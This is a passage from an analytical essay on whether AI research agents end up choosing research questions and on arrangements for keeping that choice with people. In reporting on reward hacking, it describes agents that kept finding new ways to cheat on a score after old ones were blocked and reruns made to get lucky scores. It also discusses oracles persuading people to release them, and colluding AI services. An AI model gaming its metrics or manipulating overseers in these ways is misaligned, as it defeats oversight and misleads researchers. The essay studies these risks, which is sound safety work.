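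Participants' level of control also had little to do with their sense of ownership. Liu and colleagues analysed answers from 51 people, of whom 8 called the proposal their own work, 16 called it the AI's and 27 said it was co-created. People who claimed ownership usually stressed where the idea came from, while those who credited the AI stressed who had done the writing. One participant with low control claimed credit for 90% of the idea, and some with intensive control gave most of the credit to the AI. Researchers' sense of owning a project is therefore a poor measure of how much of it they decided.

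The index of creativity support measures how helpful people found the system. Liu and colleagues did not compare the quality of the proposals across the three versions, so their study can't show whether more control led to better research. The study also used GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which are much weaker than the models in the other three studies. A longer project might have given people more reason to use the finer controls.

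### Better scores and different aims

The evidence that human direction improves scores is weak. On problems with a good metric, an AAR that starts from a researcher's idea does about as well as one that doesn't. Vague directions helped in one experiment, but the reasons may have little to do with human judgement. A laboratory that wants only the highest score on an existing benchmark may soon have little reason to ask its researchers for methods.

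People still chose the aim of the research. To compare runs with and without a researcher's idea, Chen and colleagues had to judge both by the same benchmarks, so both groups pursued the same aim. Equal scores show that either starting point could serve that aim, but we can't tell from them what the agents would have pursued if they had chosen the aim themselves.

Changing the benchmarks had a much larger effect than changing the starting idea. In one run, a team of AARs had a single benchmark for protecting a model against prompt injection, in which text that the model reads contains hidden instructions. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the other worse by 11.9% of the gap. A person who approved only the first benchmark would have limited the project to one narrow form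 of the problem, probably without meaning to.

The rules about side effects mattered just as much. In a week-long run, AARs tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring submission scored 48.0, more than twice the winner's 21.6, and was safer on nine of the ten measures. It was disqualified under a rule Chen and colleagues had set in advance, because it made the model too ready to refuse harmless requests. Without that rule, the same agents would have produced a model that was safer by these measures but less useful. The score could not determine how much helpfulness was worth giving up for safety, so someone had to decide.

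Fujimura's five runs come closest to letting agents choose an aim, but they have no equivalent of the PGR because there is no agreed measure of whether a question was worth asking. Two AI reviewers rated the questions only slightly above the middle of a five-point scale. In 19 of their 20 reviews, they found that a reader could partly guess the main answer from how the agent had set up the study. Nobody has yet compared these questions with ones that people chose within the same area.

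Chen and colleagues think their results support a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, AARs find promising methods, and people refine them. The experiments support the second step better than the other two, because they didn't test who should choose the benchmarks or whether people can improve the methods afterwards. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in earlier models for anyone to measure. In those cases, the AARs have nothing to improve until someone notices the failure and decides that it matters.

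## Whether a model can produce ideas without choosing questions of its own

In most of these experiments people set the aim, and the agents chose many smaller questions on the way to it. Some people who work on AI safety think this is unavoidable. On their view, good ideas come only from a process that already selects questions, so nobody can keep that selection outside the model. The argument has four premises:

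1. Finding a good new idea takes a long search.
2. A long search requires decisions about what to look into next.
3. Those decisions serve some standard of progress.
4. A strong enough standard behaves like a goal.

The conclusion is that a model good enough to supply the ideas will have something like a goal of its own, which will influence what people study. This also assumes that the goal extends beyond the question people gave the model. If the model's goal were only to answer that question as well as possible, people would still choose the questions.

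### The dispute over tool AI

The argument grew out of a 2012 dispute between Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Karnofsky complained that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. This part of his critique appears on the forum LessWrong as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

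Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to follow or ignore. Tools and agents both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person. If programmers can separate these two steps, they can replace the instruction to act with an instruction to display the result. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a program to deceive anyone, since nothing in it aims at getting the action carried out.

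He also considered the objection that a tool would have to go out and collect data. He answered that it could work with the data it has and, if more would help, suggest what to collect and explain why. Once its suggestions had proved reliable, people could let it collect particular kinds of data without their review. People would therefore decide what to look into next at first, and gradually hand those decisions to the tool.

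Yudkowsky had already argued against this in an earlier essay, which Karnofsky quotes. He argued that even an AI that only answers questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to plan what to learn and pick its answers from a vast number of possible responses. Karnofsky found the passage vague and pointed out that ordinary software also does a lot of optimising and works perfectly well as a tool.

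Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, was more specific. Karnofsky had sketched a program that goes through every possible action and reports the best. No real planner can do that, and Google Maps does not check every route. Yudkowsky's example of what it might do instead is A*, a standard search method. A* repeatedly extends the partial route with the lowest value of

f = g + h,

where g is the distance covered so far and h is an estimate of the distance left. If h never overestimates, A* finds the shortest route. A faster version multiplies h by a weight w greater than 1, which favours partial routes that already seem close to the destination. The route it finds can be up to w times as long as the shortest. With a weight of 1.5 and a shortest route of 100 km, the driver may get any route up to 150 km long, and which one depends on details of the algorithm. Two programs with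 the same map, destination and measure of distance can show the driver different routes.

The same thing happens when people can score any single answer perfectly. Anyone can count the moves in a solution to a Rubik's Cube, but researchers took about 30 years to establish that 20 moves are always enough and sometimes necessary. For harder problems, Yudkowsky expects the system's answer to reflect both what the user asked for and whatever is easy for the system to invent.

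This is a good argument that a proposer's way of searching influences the option set, but a much weaker one that the proposer has goals. A* determines which roads to examine, but its formula doesn't favour any particular destination, so it searches just as thoroughly for whichever town the driver enters.

Yudkowsky's point about explaining a plan is harder to answer. Suppose a system has two plans for rescuing someone's grandmother from a burning house, and one of them destroys her music collection. Every plan has countless effects, so the system has to select which ones to mention, and a fixed display routine cannot select them well. The system needs a model of what matters to the user, and it will leave out the music if that model doesn't include it. Such errors will be hard to see from the summary. Karnofsky replied that programmers regularly build understandable interfaces for calculations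 nobody could follow directly. Yudkowsky doubted that this would extend to more complex systems, and mentioned the winning entry in a Netflix competition to predict film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms.

### How much search a new idea takes

A commenter on Yudkowsky's reply thought that a system doing extended research, with its own new ideas and internal experiments, would be much more effective and much riskier than a chess program with a fixed way of searching. Whether it would be more effective depends on how new the ideas have to be. The models in Kanke's experiment produced many worthwhile follow-up studies with little search. But Jaffe and Sherburn found nothing fundamentally new in their models' submissions, so more original ideas may well take a longer search.

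Some arithmetic shows why a long search tends to involve choosing a direction. Suppose the value of proposals follows a normal distribution and somebody wants one 5 standard deviations above average. About one independent proposal in 3.5 million is that good. Now suppose the search goes in stages, each producing variations on the best result so far, with the same spread around that result. About one variation in 6.3 improves on its starting point by at least 1 standard deviation, so reaching the target through five such improvements takes about 32 proposals on average.

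The saving is enormous, but it depends on the generous assumptions that good ideas can be reached in steps and that somebody can recognise a step in the right direction. It also requires deciding at each stage what to build on, which supports the second premise but doesn't settle who decides. In the example, a person could make the decisions, since there are only five, with about six proposals to read for each.

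*Cyborgism* (2023), a LessWrong essay by Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus, proposes roughly this arrangement for alignment research. The person supplies the aims and the sense of where a line of thought is going, so the language model can supply variations without having a lasting aim of its own. One of the essay's examples is Loom, an interface that displays several continuations of a text as branches of a tree. The person picks a branch, asks the model to continue it, and goes back to an earlier fork if the results are disappointing.

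A person who spends five minutes choosing a branch at each stage would need more than 80 hours for a search with a thousand stages, and agents can run far longer searches. She also needs good judgement, since someone who cannot recognise partial progress gains nothing from choosing at every stage. She may miss branches that the model doesn't offer, though at each fork she can notice what is missing and write the branch herself.

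### Systems that choose what to learn

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, made the best-known argument that people will hand these decisions over. His essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that agents will be better than tools at acting, which makes them worth more money, and also better at learning and inference. He reasons that a system that chooses which data to learn from, which experiments to run, how long to think and what to look up will become more capable than one that takes whatever it is given.

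Choosing each test based on earlier results can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a compound becomes toxic at some dose between 0 and 1,000 units, and researchers want to locate that dose to within one unit. If they test doses at random, they need about 2,000 tests before the gap between the nearest tested doses on either side of the threshold averages one unit. A system that chooses each dose can test 500, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the interval. It needs 10 tests if none gives a false result.

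Each test in this sequence is a small research question that can't be listed in advance, because it depends on the result of the previous test. So Branwen is right that a capable proposer needs to select questions in this sense. But the halving procedure doesn't determine whether toxicity is worth studying. If someone asks about effectiveness instead, the system applies the same procedure to effectiveness.

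Karnofsky's tool could keep most of the advantage here by recommending each dose and waiting for approval, since ten approvals take little work. His answer works less well for the other decisions on Branwen's list. A model that reasons for hours decides thousands of times whether to pursue or drop an idea, and people couldn't approve each decision without losing the benefit of delegating. At best, they can set the conditions under which the model makes these decisions and check the results.

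### When a standard of progress becomes a goal

Any such decision needs a standard, and the standard can be quite modest. One that suits research is expected information gain. If H is the uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, measured in bits, the gain from an experiment is

H before the experiment − the average of H after it.

With four equally likely hypotheses, the uncertainty is 2 bits. An experiment that shows which pair contains the true one removes 1 bit. An experiment that only tests one hypothesis against the other three removes about 0.81 bits on average. A system that picks the experiment expected to remove the most uncertainty would run the first.

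Whether this amounts to a goal worth worrying about depends mainly on which hypotheses are in the set. If people have fixed the four hypotheses, they have also fixed the question, and the system seeks only information that bears on it. If the standard is to learn as much as possible about anything, the system has to pick its own topics, and it will pick the ones where information is easiest to get. The last premise is much more plausible for the second standard, which people don't need to adopt if they want answers to their own questions.

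Yoshua Bengio and colleagues built a whole design around a standard that concerns only beliefs. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) they propose a "Scientist AI" with two main parts. One generates theories that might explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. The theories get their weights from Bayes' rule:

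P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory).

The system gives more weight to a theory that was plausible to begin with and made the data likely. It is meant to explain the world without trying to change it or to please anyone. People could use it to suggest hypotheses, or to estimate the risk of harm from an action proposed by a separate AI agent and block the action if that risk is too high.

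This directly challenges the inference from search to goals. Finding good theories among all possible ones takes a great deal of search, and the standard is demanding, but the system is scored on how closely it matches probabilities that the data and the starting assumptions already determine. It cannot raise its score by getting people to study something else. The design is also well suited to the bad lot problem, since it is supposed to keep many rival theories under consideration instead of settling on the best one it has.

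The exact calculation is infeasible, so a real system would have to approximate it, and the approximation will find some theories more easily than others. Yudkowsky's point about route planners applies to theories too. Somebody also has to decide which experiments to run. If a program takes the system's estimates, chooses the most informative experiment, runs it and feeds back the result, the combination selects questions and acts on them, even though neither part does so alone. Bengio and colleagues describe a design and give reasons to expect it to be safe, but they don't show that a system built this way would match an agent at finding new ideas, which Branwen disputes.

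### Splitting the work among services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, accepts that an AI system may need to be very good at search, but tries to limit the goals it searches for. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services with bounded tasks. In engineering design, for example, one service would turn a conversation with the client into a specification. Another would repeatedly generate candidate designs, simulate them and score them against the client's objectives. No service would have the task of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world.

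His most useful distinction is between an adviser optimised to produce results and one optimised to produce results given that the client accepts its advice. Suppose plan A is worth 10 to a client and has a 30% chance of being accepted, while plan B is worth 6 and has a 90% chance. The first adviser values A at 3 and B at 5.4, so it recommends B. It would do better still by making A sound more attractive than it is. The second adviser values A at 10 and B at 6, so it recommends A. It gains nothing by changing the odds of acceptance, so it has no reason to manipulate the client.

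If developers could train a model to this second standard, it could search hard for good plans without trying to influence which one people choose. That would remove one way that supplying ideas could give a model control. Drexler warns that competition may work against this, since a company that measures success by demand for its advice will end up with advice that appeals to people. A research assistant trained on whether scientists accept its proposals would have the same problem.

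But the second standard does not determine which plans the client sees. Drexler suggests offering a set of Pareto-optimal options, which are plans that no other plan beats on one measure without doing worse on another. If a hundred plans vary independently on two measures, such as cost and speed, an average of about 5 will be Pareto-optimal. With five measures, the average rises to about 44. Some further rule has to cut those 44 plans to a readable list, and that rule has agenda-setting power even if no part of the system is trying to persuade anyone.

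In a later essay, Drexler calls this arrangement an open agency. People prompt several generative models with goals, and the models return varied plans. Separate models criticise and compare the plans, and others carry out the chosen one in small steps with budgets and schedules. The process discards most of what the models generate. His newer essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, leaves the choice among plans to people, with AI advisers to point out problems.

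A common objection to dividing the work among AI services is that either each service is too limited to invent anything, or one is intelligent enough to pose the whole problem of a system with its own aims. Drexler's design does not rely on limited services. He stresses that it divides roles rather than competence, so the same very capable model could fill all of them. The design relies for safety on bounded tasks and on critics with no reason to cover for the proposer, because he thinks collusion between such systems would require peculiar and fragile conditions.

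That reply is reasonable about deception but less complete about direction. Critics can find faults in the plans they receive, but if they learned from the same literature as the proposers, they may fail to notice that a plan is missing, even without colluding. Drexler also expects leaders to keep making strategic decisions, because a system able to make excellent decisions could suggest excellent options instead. Under time pressure, he says, a leader could scan the options and make "a quick, gut choice". The leader would then keep formal authority, but the systems that proposed the options would have most of the real authority.

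### From smaller questions to preferences

Choosing what to test next to answer someone's question is therefore different from preferring that people ask some questions rather than others. Choosing tests can still change a project a great deal, because when nobody has settled what would count as an answer, any approach brings its own definitions and narrower questions. People can fix this by specifying the question better, but a model that preferred some questions to others might work against the specification.

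To show that a model prefers certain topics, researchers would have to distinguish preference from habit. A model that returns to familiar topics only because they are easy to generate would stop when people ruled them out or asked for something else. If it had a preference, it would find another way back to them. It might rate rival questions unfairly, put less effort into them, or accept a lower score to stay on its favoured subject. To connect the preference with search, researchers would also have to show that it grows as models do longer research, with other parts of their training held fixed.

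Most of the relevant results from 2026 look like habits rather than agendas. Fujimura's agents kept returning to the same satellite data, but the selection rules encouraged this, and the agents changed topic when their instructions changed. Chen and colleagues' agents relied on one familiar technique against sycophancy. Where Kirgis and colleagues' agents gave up their main aims, poor data and lack of persistence explain this better than attachment to another question. The models that Baig and colleagues studied tended to favour proposals close to the prompt, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a model with an agenda.

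The agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment come closest to supporting the last premise. They kept finding new ways to cheat after the researchers had blocked the old ones, as one would expect of a system with a goal. But the goal was the score that people had given them, and nothing in the results suggests that their behavior depended on whether the score measured weak-to-strong supervision or something else. A strong standard did behave like a goal here, and it harmed the project because it matched the question badly.

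Models show some preferences among tasks. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the model tended to avoid tasks that could contribute to harm when given the choice. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that the choices of more capable models fit a single consistent ranking better. These results count against the idea that models are indifferent to everything except the prompt, but they don't show that search causes the preferences. Developers train models to avoid harmful requests, and larger models differ from smaller ones in many ways besides how well they search. A stated choice between two outcomes may also have little effect on which experiments a model proposes.

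Drexler attributes the general lack of such preferences to how developers make these systems. In his November 2025 essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, he contrasts training with biological evolution and describes the result as "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence to a task when somebody gives it one. This fits the way Fujimura's agents changed topic on request. But his argument is about how systems behave by default, and developers increasingly train models on long tasks where the model must keep pursuing an aim through many setbacks. That training could lead models that persist on assigned questions to persist on questions of their own, or it could simply produce more persistent assistants.

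An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could train two copies of one model on long investigations of the same subjects, letting the first pick its own subquestions and having people or a fixed program pick them for the second. They could then give both models new research areas, ask each for candidate questions, and see whether the first kept steering towards particular subjects after people had ruled them out. The training would have to reward both models equally across subjects, because otherwise a preference might come from the rewards and not from the practice of choosing.

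## Arrangements for keeping the choice of question with people

A model can steer a project through the options it offers and the definitions that come with them, even if it has no preferences. Several arrangements might limit this. Researchers devised most of them for other purposes, such as confining a dangerous AI or making product ideas more varied, so much of the evidence is indirect.

| Arrangement | What the person does | What the model does | Closest test |
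|---|---|---|---|
| Writing first | Writes the question and the standards of choice before seeing proposals | Proposes afterwards | An experiment with a writing task |
| Fixed metric | Chooses what to measure | Chooses the methods | Several in alignment research |
| Closed list | Writes every option | Picks or ranks | None known for research questions |
| Several sources | Adds human proposals and selects | Models from different developers propose separately | Product ideas and research ideas |
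| Protected fallback | Keeps another project ready | Proposes | None known |
| Named chooser | Gives reasons and answers for the choice | Proposes, and may rank | A social science experiment that combined several measures |
| Sampling the discards | Reads a random sample of rejected proposals | Filters, and keeps a full record | None known |

### Writing the question down first

A researcher can write down her question, what would count as an answer and how she will judge proposals before she sees any output from a model. The written record helps her notice when a proposal answers a different question, or when her standards have loosened.

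*Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing this. The researchers asked 60 people to think of points supporting a claim about health. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the others had to save three ideas of their own before using it. The second group produced more ideas that were also less like the model's, but took about 24% longer. Part of the difference in similarity comes from the design, since the second group's lists could include the three ideas they wrote without the model. Participants needed no expertise and did not have to worry about whether their ideas were factual, so the study is weak evidence about research.

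Writing first does not give her new options. If she has never thought of a line of research, her standards will not cover it and may exclude it. She also commits to a question when she knows least. The Sea Lords in Simon's example wrote a better specification after they had seen some sketches. She can keep that benefit by revising the question later, as long as she dates each change and records what prompted it.

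Heidari and Mohseni treat advice about the order in which people and AI work only as good practice. A dated file would not make that order checkable, because it would show when a researcher wrote her question but not what she had already asked a model.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes a similar rule for AI systems, which would have to register each hypothesis in a machine-readable repository before running any simulation or automated laboratory test. Chen and colleagues used a small version of this rule in their experiment with AARs. Each agent wrote a short paper describing its method before training and could not change the paper after seeing the results. The rule stops an agent from rewriting its hypothesis to fit the results, but the agent still chooses the hypothesis. Chen and colleagues did not measure the rule's effect.

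### Letting a metric carry the question

If people fix a metric and leave the methods to a model, the model cannot use its own standard of success. But the metric then replaces the question, and any difference between the two becomes a flaw in the project.

In Chen and colleagues' work on deception, for example, the agents' score came from the MASK benchmark, which tests whether a model under pressure says something it knows is false. A model that misleads people using only true statements could get a perfect score. Someone who wanted to reduce deception in general would therefore get an answer to a narrower question, though lying under pressure may be a sensible place to start.

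Their safeguard for the models' general abilities also had a gap. It disqualified a method only if the trained model's confidence interval on a test fell entirely below the original model's, which required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. The reported methods for all ten failures made the models worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, yet all passed. The number of test questions determined how large a drop was allowed, and nobody decided that such a drop was acceptable in exchange for safety.

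Agents can also game a metric. In the same experiment, a monitor detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that reran a method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The main drawback of this arrangement is the work of building and checking the metric. Chen and colleagues read about 25 test items and 25 model responses for each benchmark before accepting it. A new concern may have no benchmark, in which case people have to decide on the question before they can build one.

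### Choosing from a list that people wrote

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a way to get help from an AI that nobody trusts. They imagine an extremely intelligent system, called an oracle, that can only answer questions but would use its answers to persuade people to release it. Their low-bandwidth oracle can only pick from a list of answers that people already consider safe, so it cannot argue for its choice.

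People can write the list of options and have the model choose from it, which reverses the usual arrangement. A laboratory might list 16 projects and ask the model which is most likely to succeed, so the answer carries at most four bits of information. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the list "partially defines the question". The rest is defined by how people reward the answer.

That reward is hard to set for research, because the laboratory can't tell how good the oracle's choice was without something to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and another project drawn at random from the list, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. People can judge the difference as subjectively as they like. But the second project costs money, and the laboratory will learn slowly whether the oracle is any good. An oracle that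 chose at random would win at least eight of ten comparisons about 5% of the time, and one that wins three-quarters of comparisons in the long run would do so only about half the time.

The design also requires the oracle to maximize only its reward for the current answer. Otherwise, it could give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Two oracles that each supply half of a long answer could do the same. An answer can also become true because the oracle gave it, for instance if researchers work harder on the project it names.

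If people write a closed list of projects and the model only picks from it, the model can't leave options out or argue for its favourite, but it can still pick a bad project. The list will also lack anything people left out, and they lose the new ideas that are often the reason for asking a model. *Contest*, a post offering $1,000 for good questions to put to oracles restricted in this way, adds that people can no longer have long discussions with the system to clarify terms.

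### Several models and some human proposals

Asking several models for proposals should make the list depend less on one model's tendencies. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, tested this on ideas for products that students might buy for under $50. On their measure of variety, where higher scores mean more variety, students' ideas scored 0.773 and a mixture of ideas from four companies' models scored 0.763. The difference was not statistically significant.

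However, the best single model scored 0.756, so mixing hardly improved on it. Mixing is more useful when people can't tell in advance which model will give varied ideas. One model outside the mixture scored only 0.495, partly because so many of its ideas were for desk organisers. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the results may differ for research ideas. In Tang and Yang's study, mixing models closed less than half of the gap with human papers.

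Terwiesch and colleagues also tried a version of the plan in which people choose the question. When they gave GPT-4o students' ideas and asked it to solve the same problems in different ways, its score rose from 0.679 to 0.739. Random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, raised it to 0.757. So varied starting points may matter more than human judgement here, which fits the experiments with AARs.

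Human proposals are also useful because they may include something that no model suggests. When Terwiesch and colleagues increased the number of GPT-4o's ideas from 100 to 1,000, the average student idea had a closer match among them. But for the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance to its closest match fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. Including human proposals means more reading, and someone has to develop them as fully as the models' proposals to make the comparison fair.

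### Being able to refuse, and giving reasons

A laboratory can keep one project of its own funded and staffed, so that people can reject all of the model's proposals and still have work to do. This leaves fewer resources for the model's proposals, and managers may be tempted to cut the project when money is short. The laboratory may still miss better ideas that neither its researchers nor the model proposed.

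Giving people a "none of these" option is not enough if choosing it has no effect on which research is pursued. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) let experts mark both proposals in a pair as bad, but its main ranking counted that as a draw. This makes sense for comparing models, but a laboratory that used the same rule would still pursue one of two bad proposals.

Published guidance for scientists puts more weight on making a named person accountable for the choice. This discourages people from approving a question without thinking, but it doesn't reveal what the list left out, and it may push them towards questions that are easy to defend. Heidari and Mohseni add that people should disclose when they override an AI's proposal. They also cite Branas and Levine, who take the stricter position that research questions should come from human minds.

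Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) ran the closest test of such an arrangement in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*. They tried two versions of an AI research system on four datasets, including UK Biobank and population registers from Qing-dynasty China. In the first, a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and publication, while fixed code handled the data and the statistics. In the second, the model did everything. Experts found critical failures in 16% of runs of the first version and 72% of runs of the second.

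The fixed code accounted for some of the improvement, though a further 80 runs suggest that the human approvals helped too. The reviewers judged whether the data could answer the question and whether the results were coherent, but not whether the question was worth asking, so the experiment is better evidence about reliability than about direction.

### The arithmetic of attention

Most of these arrangements require someone to read the proposals. If a run yields 150 proposals and each takes 20 minutes to read, the reading takes 50 hours, more than a normal working week. Reading the proposals also costs more than producing them. Chen and colleagues estimate that an AAR costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the graphics processor, and they pay researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, running five agents for 48 hours costs $960, while 50 hours of reading costs $7,500.

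Zhu and colleagues have a formula for dividing a supervisor's effort between one decision, such as choosing the question, and general oversight. If there are n candidates, the best share for the decision is

(1/a) × ln(χna/b),

where a and b measure how productive her attention is at the decision and elsewhere, and χ is higher when the candidates are closer in quality. With a = 8, b = 2 and χ = 1, the share rises from 46% for ten candidates to 80% for 150. It rises slowly because Zhu and colleagues assume that a given amount of attention cuts the burden by the same proportion however many candidates there are. If someone has to read every proposal, the work grows as fast as the list.

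If a model reads the proposals first and passes on the ten it scores highest, the researcher needs only three hours and 20 minutes, but the model has made most of the choice. Suppose its scores correlate at 0.3 with her judgement, and both are normally distributed. The proposal she would have liked best then has only about a 23% chance of reaching her. If a colleague whose scores correlate at 0.5 with hers does the filtering instead, the chance is about 42%.

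### When model judges disagree with experts

*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) reports similar correlations for the quality of research ideas. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate hypotheses that models had based on the scientists' own papers, and the model judges did about as poorly. *IdeaScientist* (2026) and *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) report more favourable results.

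| Source | What people and models judged | Model judges with experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* | Research ideas | Correlation of 0.307 | 0.501 |
| Bao and colleagues | Hypotheses | Correlation of 0.35 at most | No comparable figure |
| *IdeaScientist* | 50 research proposals | Correlation of 0.51 to 0.59 for the top three judges | 0.56 |
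| Chen, Zhao and colleagues | Pairs of computer science proposals | 72.56% for the best judge | 56.8% |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Pairs of finished reports | 68% | 58% |

The last three rows overstate how well the models did. *IdeaScientist* compares each judge with the average of two experts, which is steadier than either expert alone. A third expert who agreed with the first two as much as they agree with each other would correlate with that average at about 0.63. In *Ideation Arena*, experts could also choose a tie or reject both proposals, and their agreement on another measure was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two percentages may therefore not be comparable. *The Alien Space of Science* covers only ten pairs of reports. On AI safety proposals, Baig and colleagues found that the best model did much worse than researchers.

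Where models agree with experts less often than experts agree with one another, a colleague is a better first reader of proposals than a model. A model can still remove duplicates and proposals that need a dataset nobody can get, but it should not make broader decisions about feasibility, since that was the model judges' weakest area in *Ideation Arena*.

A second model is a poor check on the first. *LitReview Arena* (2026) reports that two model judges of literature reviews agreed with each other at a rate above 0.7 on every measure, even where they agreed poorly with experts. Models may share a bias toward polished text. Fujimura's critic, also a second model, never changed the agents' choice, though the rules discouraged such changes.

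A model that Bao and colleagues trained on experts' ratings correctly predicted which of two biology hypotheses a scientist would call more novel 69% of the time, while ready-made models were close to chance. But scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more feasible and more likely to be true, so a filter trained on those ratings would probably favour familiar ideas.

People can check a filter by reading a random sample of the proposals it discarded. Reading 20 of 140 discards takes under seven hours. If 35 of the discards were worth reading, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them. If only seven were, the chance would be about 67%, and a single outstanding proposal would have a 14% chance of being in the sample. Finding no good proposals offers only limited reassurance, since this would still happen about 5% of the time if 18 of the discards were good.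 Sampling can therefore expose a filter that consistently rejects good proposals, but it will seldom find the best one rejected. It also requires the system to record everything it rejects, as Fujimura's agents did with their 77 candidates.

The researcher could also skip the filter and read only the questions. Each fits in a sentence or two, so reading 150 would take two and a half hours at one minute each, or seven and a half at the three minutes per hypothesis that Bao and colleagues' respondents averaged. She would also be less swayed by the model's arguments, since she wouldn't see the page it can attach to every idea. A sentence is enough for her to tell whether she wants the answer, though not whether the project would work.

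### From a concern to a chosen question

Nobody has tested all these arrangements together, but a made-up project shows how they could work together. Suppose a researcher worries that AI assistants that remember their users become less willing to correct them. Before consulting a model, she spends three hours writing down the concern, three questions about it and the standards she will use to judge them. Her standards are that the answer should change how developers build memory into assistants and that a negative result should still be worth having. Two colleagues separately write three questions each. Her fallback, a study of how models admit mistakes, already has a year's funding.

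Three models, each from a different developer, receive the concern but not the people's questions, and each writes 50 proposals. A filter removes duplicates and proposals that need unavailable data, leaving 90. The researcher reads only the question in each remaining proposal, which takes an hour and a half, then spends an hour checking 12 of the 60 discards. Two of the 12 are about changes over several months. The filter had rejected them because public datasets contain only single conversations, but her group could simulate longer histories. She corrects the rule and looks through the proposals it restores.

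She then chooses nine of the models' proposals and adds one from each of the three people. Someone outside the group puts all 12 into the same one-page format and removes the authors' names. She and a colleague score them separately, discuss their disagreements and act only on preferences that both still hold strongly. Reading takes her four hours and the discussion two, which brings her total to about eleven and a half hours, compared with 50 for reading every proposal in full.

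Two questions remain. The first is whether an assistant that remembers a user's mistaken belief corrects it less often in later conversations than an assistant without memory. The second is whether users trust an assistant more once it stops correcting them. A fourth model, which wrote none of the proposals, sees only these two questions. She asks it which one the group is more likely to finish in three months, and it may answer "first" or "second". It answers "first". She agrees, and also prefers that question to her fallback. She records that developers could act on an answer to the first question by changing what an assistant remembers, but that she does not know what they would do with an answer to the second. She also records what would have made her refuse both.

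All 150 of the models' proposals started from her suspicion that memory is the cause. If assistants become more agreeable because conversations get longer, that explanation may not appear in any of the proposals. She could have given one model the vaguer concern that assistants stop correcting people, though she would then have had to read more proposals unrelated to memory.

If the study finds an effect, the group will want agents to look for ways to reduce it. She will measure their progress by the percentage of planted mistakes that an assistant corrects. An agent could raise that percentage by training the assistant to contradict everyone, so she also counts the true beliefs that the assistant wrongly disputes. Neither number would show whether a correction was so gentle that the user missed it, so she reads a sample of conversations every week. An agent must ask her before changing either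 measure, because that would change the question.
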